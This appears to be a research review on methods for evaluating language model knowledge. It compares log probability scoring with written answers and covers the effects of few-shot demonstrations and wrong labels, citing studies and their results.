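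These A-or-B results still rest on probabilities. Pasternak ran each question twice with the sentences swapped, and counted it as correct if the two right answers had a higher summed log probability than the two wrong ones. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 when A is right and 0.6 when B is right. The right answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, with a product of 0.28, and the wrong ones have 0.3 and 0.6, with a product of 0.18. The question counts as correct, although "A" was the more probable answer both times. The method corrects for a preference for one letter, so it can detect knowledge that a user would not see in the replies.

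Other recent work also finds that the better method varies. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". Reading probabilities was less accurate than asking questions in nearly all the models. Pasternak also cites *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which found that asking questions can slightly outperform reading probabilities in sufficiently large models.

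Sometimes researchers cannot use the direct method of reading probabilities. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) studied how models interpret ambiguous pronouns. If a sentence mentions John and Bill and continues with "he", the probability of "he" is the same whichever man it refers to, so researchers have to ask the model which one it means.

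Papers such as *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) still cite Hu and Levy as a reason to prefer reading probabilities. The newer results support their warning that a model may fail a question despite having the knowledge, especially for small models, but they don't support a general preference for probabilities. Pasternak suggests that the two methods may measure different abilities, loosely like producing and understanding speech. If so, failure on one method alone is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

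### When the first token and the written answer disagree

A program that scores option letters often uses only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. This can misrecord the answers of instruction-tuned models, which may not begin their replies with an option letter. In an invented example, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.90, "A" 0.04 and "C" 0.02, and then writes "The answer is C." The program compares only the option letters, so it records A.

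*My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token scores with the written answers of instruction-tuned models and found large mismatches between them. The scores were also more sensitive to prompt format and more biased towards particular options. The paper warns especially about sensitive topics, where a model may decline to answer but a program that looks only at the scores for the option letters will still record a choice.

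*Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same kind of mismatch in Llama 2 7B Chat. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, the model's written answers generally scored higher than answers read from its first-token probabilities. The paper explains that reading the options' probabilities had made sense for base models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their written answers were hard to interpret.

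Both papers tested models that are now old, but the problem can arise whenever a reply doesn't begin with the answer letter. One remedy is to supply the opening words of the reply so that a letter naturally comes next. Pasternak did this in some prompts with "My answer is".

### Scored options and written answers on the same benchmarks

In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (April 2026), Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues compared log probability scores with written answers in zero-shot tests of 36 open instruction-tuned models, which had between 135 million and 70 billion parameters. They used three sets of instructions for the written answers. The strict version told the model to reply only with its final answer in a fixed format. The soft version let it reason first, as long as it ended in that format, and the free version imposed no format. The table gives average accuracy across the models.

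| Benchmark | Log probability | Strict | Soft | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 65.0% | 84.6% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 46.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% | 75.0% |
| MMLU | 39.9% | 59.4% | 62.0% | 60.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 33.2% | 51.3% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| GPQA | 25.9% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 21.1% | 38.0% | 44.3% | 42.6% |

Log probability scoring gave the lowest accuracy on all six benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options, the average model scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing with this method.

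Scoring the options gives a model no chance to reason before it answers, but this seems to explain only a small part of the difference on MMLU. Accuracy rose by 19.5 points from log probability to strict written answers, even though the strict instructions were also meant to prevent reasoning. It rose by only another 2.6 points when soft instructions let the model reason. Reasoning added more on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options, where the soft instructions gained 6.3 points over the strict ones. It added most on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems without options, where accuracy rose from 43.1% to 73.6%. Scoring options is therefore likely to understate a model's ability most on questions that need several steps of working.

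Something else must explain the rest of the difference. The prompts for written answers listed the options. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't say whether their log probability scores used the option letters or the full answer texts, or whether they corrected for length. These choices alone can change accuracy by ten points or more. The table is good evidence that the two kinds of score are not interchangeable, but the 22-point difference on MMLU isn't a general estimate of how much log probability scores understate a model's knowledge.

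Grading written answers introduces its own errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested a common automatic method, in which a program finds the text after "Final answer:" and compares it with the correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, this method lowered the measured accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points and its rank among the 36 models by almost 18 places. Llama-3 70B failed to use the required format in over 60% of its answers to open mathematics problems. Using another language model as the grader worked much better, matching human verdicts on 97.5% of 3,212 answers.

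Written answers can also vary more with small changes to the prompt. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions from MMLU after telling the model it was, for example, a woman or a migrant. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 0.020 with written answers and 0.013 with log probabilities. Lower variation makes small differences easier to detect, although a stable score can still be consistently too low.

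### Choosing an answer and producing one

A model that picks the right option from a list may be unable to give the answer without the list. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the options alone reveal by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The model reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%. It reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, so guessing gives 50%.

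The options in these benchmarks must therefore contain clues to the correct answer that have nothing to do with the question. For example, the correct answer may be the odd one out. Chandak and colleagues note that a model may not use these clues when it can also see the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B reached only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The experiment shows how many questions a model could answer without the relevant knowledge, but not how many a particular model actually answered that way.

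An alternative is answer matching. The model being tested is given the question without the options and writes an answer. Another model, given the question, then checks whether that answer matches the correct one. This only works for questions specific enough to have one correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose written answers a program can check reliably. They measured how closely several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's verdicts, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

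| Method | Agreement with checked written answers (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 grading without the correct answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B matching against the correct answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 matching against the correct answer | 0.98 |

With multiple choice, in 85% of the disagreements the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer. This matters for predicting how well a model will answer users' open questions. It matters less if knowing a fact means ranking it above the alternatives, because recognising the right answer is then enough. Scoring answer texts by log probability also measures this kind of ranking, even when the prompt doesn't list them.

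### Comparing open and closed models

Anyone can download an open model and read the probability it assigns to any text. The developer of a closed model controls what its interface returns, so researchers often have to test closed models by their written answers. A table comparing open and closed models can therefore mix the two methods.

Raimondi and colleagues used both methods in their graduate-level mathematics test. They read log probabilities where they could, because this avoids errors in extracting answers and gives the same result every time. With that method, the best open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, reached 89.4%. For the closed models, they listed the options in the prompt, asked for a number in a fixed format, and marked any reply that broke the format as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.9%, GPT-5 90.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 86.5%.

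Raimondi and colleagues describe the best open model as approaching the closed ones. Its score differs from Claude's by 1.5 points, but a change of method can produce much larger differences. The open model might score higher or lower than Claude if both wrote their answers. A fair comparison would ask the open models for written answers in the same format and could report their log probability scores separately.

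OpenAI has reduced access to log probabilities. Hu and Levy report that the company stopped providing them for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before a conference accepted their paper. OpenAI's current documentation, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but researchers cannot get log probabilities from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which do not offer it.

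Turning reasoning off does not guarantee access to log probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum about the previous series of models, a user's request for the 20 most probable alternatives to each token worked with GPT-5.4 but failed with GPT-5.4 mini. When such requests work, they return probabilities for the text the model writes. That may be enough to compare the letters A to D, if all four are among the alternatives. But researchers can't submit a full answer such as "whirlpool bath" and read its log probability, which the cloze formulation requires.

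## What correct demonstrations add to a test

Researchers can add demonstrations to any of these tests, whether they read the model's probabilities or grade its written answers. Qian and colleagues found that five demonstrations gave more useful benchmark scores than none. But a demonstration conveys several kinds of information, so a higher score alone does not show how the demonstrations helped.

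### What a demonstration conveys

Suppose a prompt shows one film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", another followed by "Sentiment: Negative", and then a review for the model to judge. The demonstrations show that the answer should be a single word and which labels are allowed. Without them, a model might write "favourable" or "four stars". They also indicate that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion and not, say, the film's genre. Demonstrations can teach a new mapping from inputs to answers as well. If the labels were "Blue" for praise and "Green" for criticism, the model could learn that only from the prompt.

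Correct demonstrations help a model show what it already knows by making the format, the labels and the task clear. When the mapping from inputs to labels is new to the model, the score also depends on how well the model learns from the prompt.

Demonstrations sometimes raise a model's score only by showing it how to format its answers. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. Their prompts told the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but common grading programs take the last number in the reply as the answer, so they marked some correct zero-shot answers wrong. Demonstrations raised the scores, apparently by getting the models to end their replies in a form the programs could read. When Cheng and colleagues graded the boxed number instead, the zero-shot prompt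 did better than the few-shot prompts.

Demonstrations can also help without adding any outside facts. Li, Wang and Li (2023), in *Are Human-Generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-Context Learning?*, asked models to write their own demonstrations for each question before answering it. GPT-4 scored 68.3% on GSM8K zero-shot, 91.5% with five human-written demonstrations and 91.7% with five of its own. On school science questions, the corresponding scores were 88.5%, 94.4% and 94.7%. The model's own demonstrations could not have added anything it had not learned in training. But they may have done more than set the format, because the model worked on similar problems first when it wrote them.

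### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model works out which familiar task the prompt calls for and then relies on what it learned in training. In task learning, it picks up a new mapping from the demonstrations. If a model uses only task recognition, it makes no difference which label goes with which input:

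> P(answer | question, input–label pairs) = P(answer | question, inputs, labels)

On the right-hand side, the model has the same inputs and the same labels but no information about how they pair up.

Pan and colleagues tested base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. They compared three kinds of demonstration. The first had correct labels in ordinary words, which allows both task recognition and task learning. The second had random labels, so only recognition could help. The third replaced each correct label with a number, letter or symbol and removed any wording that described the task, so to do well a model had to learn what each symbol stood for. Pan and colleagues matched symbols to labels again for every test question, because even "0" had a negative association.

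Given eight demonstrations with random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points, and the smallest OPT by about 5. These scores stayed roughly flat as the models got larger or the prompts got longer, but scores with symbols as labels rose with both. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with symbols as with the ordinary labels. Scores with symbols rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

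The experiment does not separate the two abilities completely. A model might link "1" with praise and "0" with criticism, and then do the sentiment task it learned in training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. A good score with symbols therefore still draws on knowledge from training. A model that has this knowledge may also score badly because it fails to link the symbols to praise and criticism.

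*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with stronger competition between them tend to be worse at in-context learning.

### Testing facts with pairs alone

Most factual tests ask a question in words, with or without demonstrations. Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, leave out the words and let the demonstrations carry the question. One of their prompts reads:

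> Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein

The prompt lists subjects and answers linked by one relation, such as people and their birth years, and ends with a new subject. If that subject is Einstein, a model that works out that the numbers are birth years, and knows his, should continue with 1879. Wu and colleagues used 50 pairs in their main tests.

They avoided words for several reasons. Wording can favour some answers over others. In an earlier study of which positions people held, "is elected" worked better than "has the position of", but "elected" also makes "president" more likely than "professor". Researchers who search through many wordings may also settle on one that happens to suit the test questions. As Hu and Levy argued, a question in words also tests whether the model understands it.

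Wu and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the open test, the model writes a fixed number of tokens and passes if they include the right answer. In the multiple-choice test, a program compares the right answer with 99 wrong ones taken from other facts about the same relation, such as other people's birth dates, so random guessing is right 1% of the time. The program chooses the option with the highest score, without correcting for length or prior probability.

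They compared the pairs with human-written wordings and with wordings a program extracted from text. The table gives average accuracy for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 12 relations.

| Prompt | Open answers | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings found by a program | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Human-written wordings | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Pairs alone | 0.61 | 0.78 |

Pairs scored 16 points higher than human-written wordings in the open test, but only 7 points higher when the program supplied the options. Supplying the options removes most of the difficulty of answering in the expected form, so much of the larger gain probably came from help with format.

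Even the 7-point gain doesn't show that pairs are better than words, because the human-written prompts in this comparison had no demonstrations and some were poor questions. One of the three prompts for a person's native language was just the person's name followed by "means". Wu and colleagues made a fairer comparison for one relation, the original broadcaster of a programme, by adding wording to each pair. Pairs alone did about as well as pairs with wording, and better for some models. This suggests that most of the improvement came from having many demonstrations, and the wording mattered little once they were there.

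Wu and colleagues then tested 49 models on 20,000 facts. Models trained further on instructions or chat usually scored below their base versions. Llama 2 70B's score fell from 0.846 to 0.739 and Gemma 7B's from 0.749 to 0.511, although one version of Mixtral stayed level. Wu and colleagues conclude that this training reduces the knowledge researchers can extract. The training may not have removed any facts, since a bare list of names and dates is ordinary text for a base model to continue but does not look much like the requests a chat model learns to answer.

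### Wrong and unknown people in the list

Wu and colleagues illustrate the two uses of demonstrations with Peter Grünberg, a physicist who was born in 1939 and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. They gave Llama 2 7B eight prompts, four with the words "was born in" and four with only names and years. The table shows how the model continued each prompt, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Demonstrations | With "was born in" | Pairs alone |
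|---|---|---|
| Fewest tried | "Munich in 1939" (0) | 2007 (1) |
| Correct years | 1939 (2) | 1939 (4) |
| Wrong years | 1939 (2) | 2007 (4, of which 3 wrong) |
| Unknown people | 1939 (2) | 2022 (4) |

The phrase "was born in" already shows that the prompt is about a person's birth, so the demonstrations only need to show that the answer should be a year. Without them, the model began its answer about Grünberg with a place, and named the wrong one (he was born in Pilsen). A demonstration that wrongly gave Einstein's birth year as 1872 did no harm, because it showed the format as well as the correct year would have.

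When a prompt contains only pairs of names and years, the model has to infer from the years which fact about each person the list gives. Given one pair, or four pairs with mostly wrong years, it answered 2007, the year of Grünberg's prize. Everyone in the list had won a Nobel Prize, so the model may have taken the years for prize years. If so, these errors don't show that it lacked the birth year, which it gave in five of the eight prompts. A researcher who had used only the list with wrong years would have recorded the birth year as unknown.

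This example covers one person and one small model, but Wu and colleagues also ran a larger test. They gave Mistral 7B a list of 200 Nobel laureates with their birth years and measured the probability the model assigned to each year. Each pair served as a test question, with all the earlier pairs as its demonstrations. The probability of the correct year rose along the list and levelled off at about 0.85.

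They then replaced 40 of the 200 pairs, scattered through the list or in one block. When the replacements were invented people with invented birth years, the model gave those years almost no probability, but the probabilities for the real laureates around them barely changed. When the replacements were real laureates with wrong years, the probabilities of nearby correct years fell markedly. This happened with both arrangements.

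The likely reason is that invented people do not contradict the pattern. Their birth years could be right as far as the model can tell, and the other 160 pairs still make the relation clear. The Grünberg prompt with unknown people had no other pairs to make it clear. A wrong year for a famous person is evidence that the list contains mistakes or something other than birth years. A model that predicts how such a list continues therefore has reason to give the true year a lower probability, even if it knows that year. Researchers who take their demonstrations from a database with errors may thus underestimate what a model knows.

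### Does completing a list show knowledge?

According to Wu and colleagues, a model that continues "France Paris; Spain Madrid; Germany" with "Berlin" knows that Berlin is related to Germany as Paris is to France. The answer does not show that the model knows the English word for this relation, "capital", or the German one, "Hauptstadt". Completing "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" shows that the model connects the word "capital" with Berlin, but not that it knows of the parallel with Paris and France.

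A model that follows Paris for France and Madrid for Spain with Berlin for Germany may not know which cities are capitals. All three are also the largest cities in their countries, so a model that had learned only about city size could give the same answer. Australia would be a better test, because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney. But after only France and Spain, "Sydney" would be a reasonable continuation, and it would be unfair to count it as an error. The demonstrations would have to include a country such as Turkey, whose capital, Ankara, is not its largest city. In general, the demonstrations need to rule out other relations that fit, and the test questions need to have different answers under those relations.

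Wu and colleagues give the example of asking a model where the German parliament is. A model that does well with lists might need to see where the French and Spanish parliaments are, while one that understands the word "capital" might need a reminder that parliaments are usually in capitals. Neither prompt shows that the model can use the fact elsewhere. This matters under stricter definitions of knowledge, which require a model that knows a fact to also grasp what follows from it. Under the more common definition, a model knows a fact if it can produce it, so the list is a fair test as long as the relation is clear.

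### Information that demonstrations give away

An objection to few-shot tests is that the demonstrations may help the model guess. The answers in a list of demonstrations can be hints, although Wu and colleagues argue that their lists don't help the model guess because they contain no wording that could hint at an answer.

A model can sometimes answer correctly by copying the answer from a demonstration. In *SMMILE* (2025), a benchmark of medical questions with images, 69 problems have at least one demonstration with the same answer as the question. *SMMILE* varies the position of these demonstrations and finds a recency bias, meaning that the demonstrations nearest the question have more influence. When the matching demonstration comes last, a model that repeats the last answer it saw would do well on the problem whether or not it understood the image.

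A model can also rule out answers that appear in the demonstrations. Each capital belongs to one country, so a model that has seen 50 capitals there can eliminate them. The benefit is small when there are many options. If 30 of 100 options had appeared in the demonstrations, a guess among the rest would be right 1.4% of the time instead of 1%. With four options, eliminating two would raise the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%.

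When many subjects share an answer, as with native languages, demonstrations also show which answers are common. A model with no information about a person can then answer with the language that appears most often in the demonstrations.

Sometimes the subject's name contains the answer, and the demonstrations show the model where to find it. Wu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 99% for publication dates and 98% for the dates of events, compared with 67% for dates of birth. Models probably don't remember publication dates so much better than birthdays. The gap may arise because some of the names include a year, as "1998 World Cup" does, and a few pairs are enough to teach a model to copy it.

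Researchers can check for these problems by removing demonstrations that share the test question's answer, and by replacing the question's subject with an invented one. If the model still favours the original answer when the subject is invented, the demonstrations or the answer options reveal it.

### Which demonstrations, and in what order

Two tests with equally correct demonstrations can still produce different scores. According to *Order Matters* (2025), earlier studies found that reordering the same demonstrations could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. On film reviews and news topics, the best orders brought models close to the best published results, while the worst left them near chance. Rearranging the prompt does not change what a model knows, so these differences come from the test.

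Part of the cause is GPT-3's bias toward labels near the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues documented. The direction of this bias may depend on the model. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT favoured labels listed earlier.

Choosing demonstrations that resemble the question doesn't always help. On *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, similar demonstrations gave nearly the same results as random ones for almost all models and tasks. Eight demonstrations were not consistently better than four.

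A single few-shot score is therefore hard to interpret. Testing with several random sets of demonstrations and reporting the average and spread is better. Wu and colleagues used five random draws for each number of pairs they tested, and the spread narrowed as they added pairs. The most accurate models needed the fewest pairs to reach a stable score, so a test with too few pairs would exaggerate the difference between strong and weak models.

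### Do demonstrations still help newer models?

Brown and colleagues introduced few-shot testing for a base model. Instruction-tuned models need it less. In *FewMMBench*, instruction-tuned models made only limited gains with demonstrations, while some base models improved by more than ten percent.

Stronger models tend to gain less from demonstrations than weaker ones. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four demonstrations on text classification. GPT-5.2 typically improved by 1–3%. Its score on AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, rose from 86.7 to 88.1 when it reasoned before answering. The much smaller Qwen3 8B often improved by more than 10%, though its score on sorting questions by type fell by about 4% when it answered directly.

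In a small study, *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) found larger differences between models. They used 200 stories from AG News and measured F1, which combines the share of a topic's stories that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that topic. The table gives the average F1 over the four topics, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | No demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 8 |
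|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

One demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B's poor score, but any number of them lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment's design may explain some of the drop. One or two demonstrations cannot cover all four topics, so they may push a model towards the topics they do cover. Dwivedi and Soni always arranged the demonstrations by topic, which could favour whichever topic came last. They also had to correct their program for reading answers, which had greatly understated Llama 3.3 70B's scores.

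In mathematics, demonstrations often include worked reasoning. Even after correcting the grading, Cheng and colleagues found that such demonstrations improved older or weaker models, including Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. Stronger models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 models, did about as well or better without them. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) reports that demonstrations clearly lowered scores on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8% zero-shot and at most 74.1% with human-written solutions from the dataset as demonstrations. A Qwen model fell from 88.6% to at most 83.4%.

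Demonstrations can more severely affect reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek writes that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" its reasoning model's performance. It recommends describing the problem directly and stating the output format, without demonstrations. The report gives no figures with this advice, and its results still include a test with three demonstrations, the reading-comprehension benchmark DROP.

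Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested whether better demonstrations would solve the problem. For each question, they retrieved similar questions with high-quality reasoning and gave them to five models, including two trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Accuracy fell for every model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points and three lowered it by up to 35. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, three demonstrations lowered it by 4 to 8 points.

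The study describes two kinds of error that models made after correct demonstrations. Sometimes a model treated the new problem as the one in the demonstration. In one case, both problems used the digits 1 to 8. The demonstration split them into two groups with sums close to 18, and the model did the same, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. In other cases, the model failed to apply a useful method from the demonstration. Accuracy partly recovered when the researchers let the model reason with the demonstration in view and then removed the demonstration before the model answered. A wrong answer after a correct demonstration therefore doesn't show that a model can't solve the problem.

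Demonstrations can still help a reasoning model when the prompt omits something important. *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had the model sort Amazon reviews into five levels. Its accuracy rose from 76.8% zero-shot to 91.3% with 30 demonstrations, although DeepSeek recommends zero-shot prompting. The boundary between neighbouring levels is partly a convention, and the demonstrations may have shown the model where that boundary lies in the dataset. If so, the zero-shot score understates how well the model understood the reviews.

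Demonstrations can also help a model use information it already has. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested this with hidden grids that had the name of a fruit on each square. The model received a list of the fruits along a random walk through the grid, and had to name the fruit two squares to the right of a given one. A few pairs of fruits from the same grid showed what the move meant. The zero-shot prompt contained information about this grid only. The few-shot prompts also included as many as 32 complete demonstrations, each with the fruits in different places, so the model could not copy an answer from them.

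Accuracy rose with demonstrations for three Qwen3 base models on all five types of grid. But a probe of the models' activations identified neighbouring fruits about equally well with and without demonstrations. The activations encoded the layout of the grid even when the models gave the wrong fruit. When Matsutani and colleagues removed the information about neighbours from the activations, predictions worsened more with demonstrations than without, which suggests that the demonstrations had made the models rely on it more.

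## Wrong labels in demonstrations

Wrong labels should do little harm if demonstrations mainly help a model recognise a familiar task, but they should mislead the model if it learns from the demonstrations which label goes with which input. Researchers began testing this systematically in 2022, and their results seemed to conflict, partly because they changed the labels in different ways.

### Kinds of wrong label

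Here is a prompt with four correctly labelled film reviews and one for the model to judge:

> Review: A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: I walked out after an hour. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: The whole cast is superb. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Review: Dull and far too long. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Review: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment:

The right answer is "Positive". To test the effect of wrong labels, a researcher changes only the words after "Sentiment:" in the demonstrations.

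| Review | Correct | Random | Half-correct | Permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | Positive | Positive | Positive | Negative |
| I walked out after an hour. | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| The whole cast is superb. | Positive | Negative | Negative | Negative |
| Dull and far too long. | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |

For random labels, the researcher in effect tosses a coin for each review, so about half the labels are right, as two of the four are here. All four would be wrong in only one prompt in 16 on average, and with 16 demonstrations, all would be wrong in only one in 65,536. Random labels therefore remove information rather than introduce a consistent error. Positive reviews are as likely to have one label as the other, so a reader who had never seen the words "Positive" and "Negative" could not work out which meant praise.

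Permuted labels still depend on the input, but they are consistently wrong. Every positive review is labeled "Negative" and every negative review "Positive", so a model that follows the demonstrations should give the wrong answer every time. When a task has more than two labels, the researcher always replaces a given label with the same wrong one, for example labeling all sports stories "Business" and all business stories "Technology".

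Half-correct labels are right in exactly half the demonstrations and permuted in the rest. With two possible labels, this is almost the same as random labels. With four, random labels are right only a quarter of the time, so half-correct labels give the model more correct demonstrations.

### Random labels seemed to do little harm

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that correct labels hardly mattered. They tested six models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but used only six of these datasets for the two largest models. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations.

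Each model was scored in two ways. The direct method puts the review first and compares how probable each label is after it. The channel method puts the label first and compares how probable the review is after each one. For example, "I would happily watch it again" should be more probable after "Positive" than after "Negative".

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, depending on the model and method. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. The loss was smallest, at 0.1 to 0.9 points, for MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large further trained on prompts containing demonstrations.

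The demonstrations usually helped even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its improvement over zero-shot on multiple choice. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues drew each wrong label separately from among the incorrect options instead of permuting the labels, so the errors followed no consistent rule on tasks with more than two labels.

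Other changes to the demonstrations often lowered scores more than wrong labels did. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from news text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels, such as "unanimity" and "wave", lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but by no more than 2 with the channel method.

Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mainly show a model what the inputs, the labels and the format look like. Pan and colleagues later called the ability to use this information task recognition. If a prompt with randomly labelled reviews raises a model's score almost as much as one with correct labels, the zero-shot score understated what the model could do.

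Some losses were larger than the averages. In the most extreme case, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on Financial Phrasebank, in which the model judges whether a sentence from the financial news is positive, neutral or negative.

### The effect varies with the setup

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) replied in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that the averages hid large differences between tasks and that other reasonable setups gave much larger losses. They tested GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on 17 classification datasets, again with 16 demonstrations, and proposed two measures of how much the labels matter.

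One is sensitivity. The researcher varies the percentage of correct labels, measures accuracy at each step, and fits a straight line:

> accuracy = constant + sensitivity × percentage of correct labels

These are GPT-J's results on SST-2, a set of film reviews:

| Correct labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 61.7% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.38, so each additional percentage point of wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 0.38 points. Across all the datasets, Yoo and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 0.309 in their setup. At that rate, going from all correct labels to all wrong ones would lower accuracy by about 31 points.

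The other measure is the ground-truth label effect ratio, or GLER. It gives the share of the benefit from demonstrations that disappears when the labels are random:

> GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

A value of 0 means that random labels work as well as correct ones, and a value of 1 means that random labels remove the whole benefit of the demonstrations. On the film reviews, GPT-J scored 75.5% zero-shot, 90.3% with correct labels and 53.6% with random labels. Correct labels raised its score by 14.8 points, and switching to random labels lowered it by 36.7, which gives a ratio of about 2.5. Yoo and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which hides how far GPT-J fell below its zero-shot score. GPT-NeoX scored 74.5%, 88.3% and 84.9% in the same three conditions, so random labels removed only about a quarter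 of the benefit.

That contrast between the models may be partly luck. GPT-NeoX averaged 84.9% with random labels but 70.8% when exactly half the labels were correct. The two averages should have been close, because random labels on a two-label task are also correct about half the time. Each is an average of only five runs, and scores in both conditions varied widely from run to run. If GPT-NeoX had averaged 70.8% with random labels, it would have lost its whole benefit as well.

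Changing the labels can also change how often each one appears in the prompt. The highest sensitivity, 0.815, came from a set of white supremacist forum posts, nearly nine in ten of which have the same label. GPT-J scored 80.5% with correct labels and 14.0% with all labels wrong. But when Yoo and colleagues shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which kept the label counts but broke the pairing between posts and labels, GPT-J scored 87.7%. Most of the drop therefore probably came from the common label disappearing from the prompt.

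This does not explain the effect in every case. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the test on unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt, the average sensitivity was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. Wrong labels mattered less when they used the channel method, corrected for label preferences, or described the task in more detail. Sensitivity rose with the number of demonstrations. It was low on tasks where the model did little better than guessing, since the model had little accuracy to lose.

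### Larger models and permuted labels

Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested whether models of different sizes would follow labels that contradicted their training. They used two-label tasks and flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from none to all. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations of each label, and each dataset had 100 test questions, always graded against the true labels. A model that ignored the flipped labels would therefore keep its accuracy, while one that followed them perfectly would score near zero when all of them were flipped.

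The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all of them swapped. It therefore gave the swapped label 77.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model must have been able to tell the two kinds of input apart, although the demonstrations may have helped it do so.

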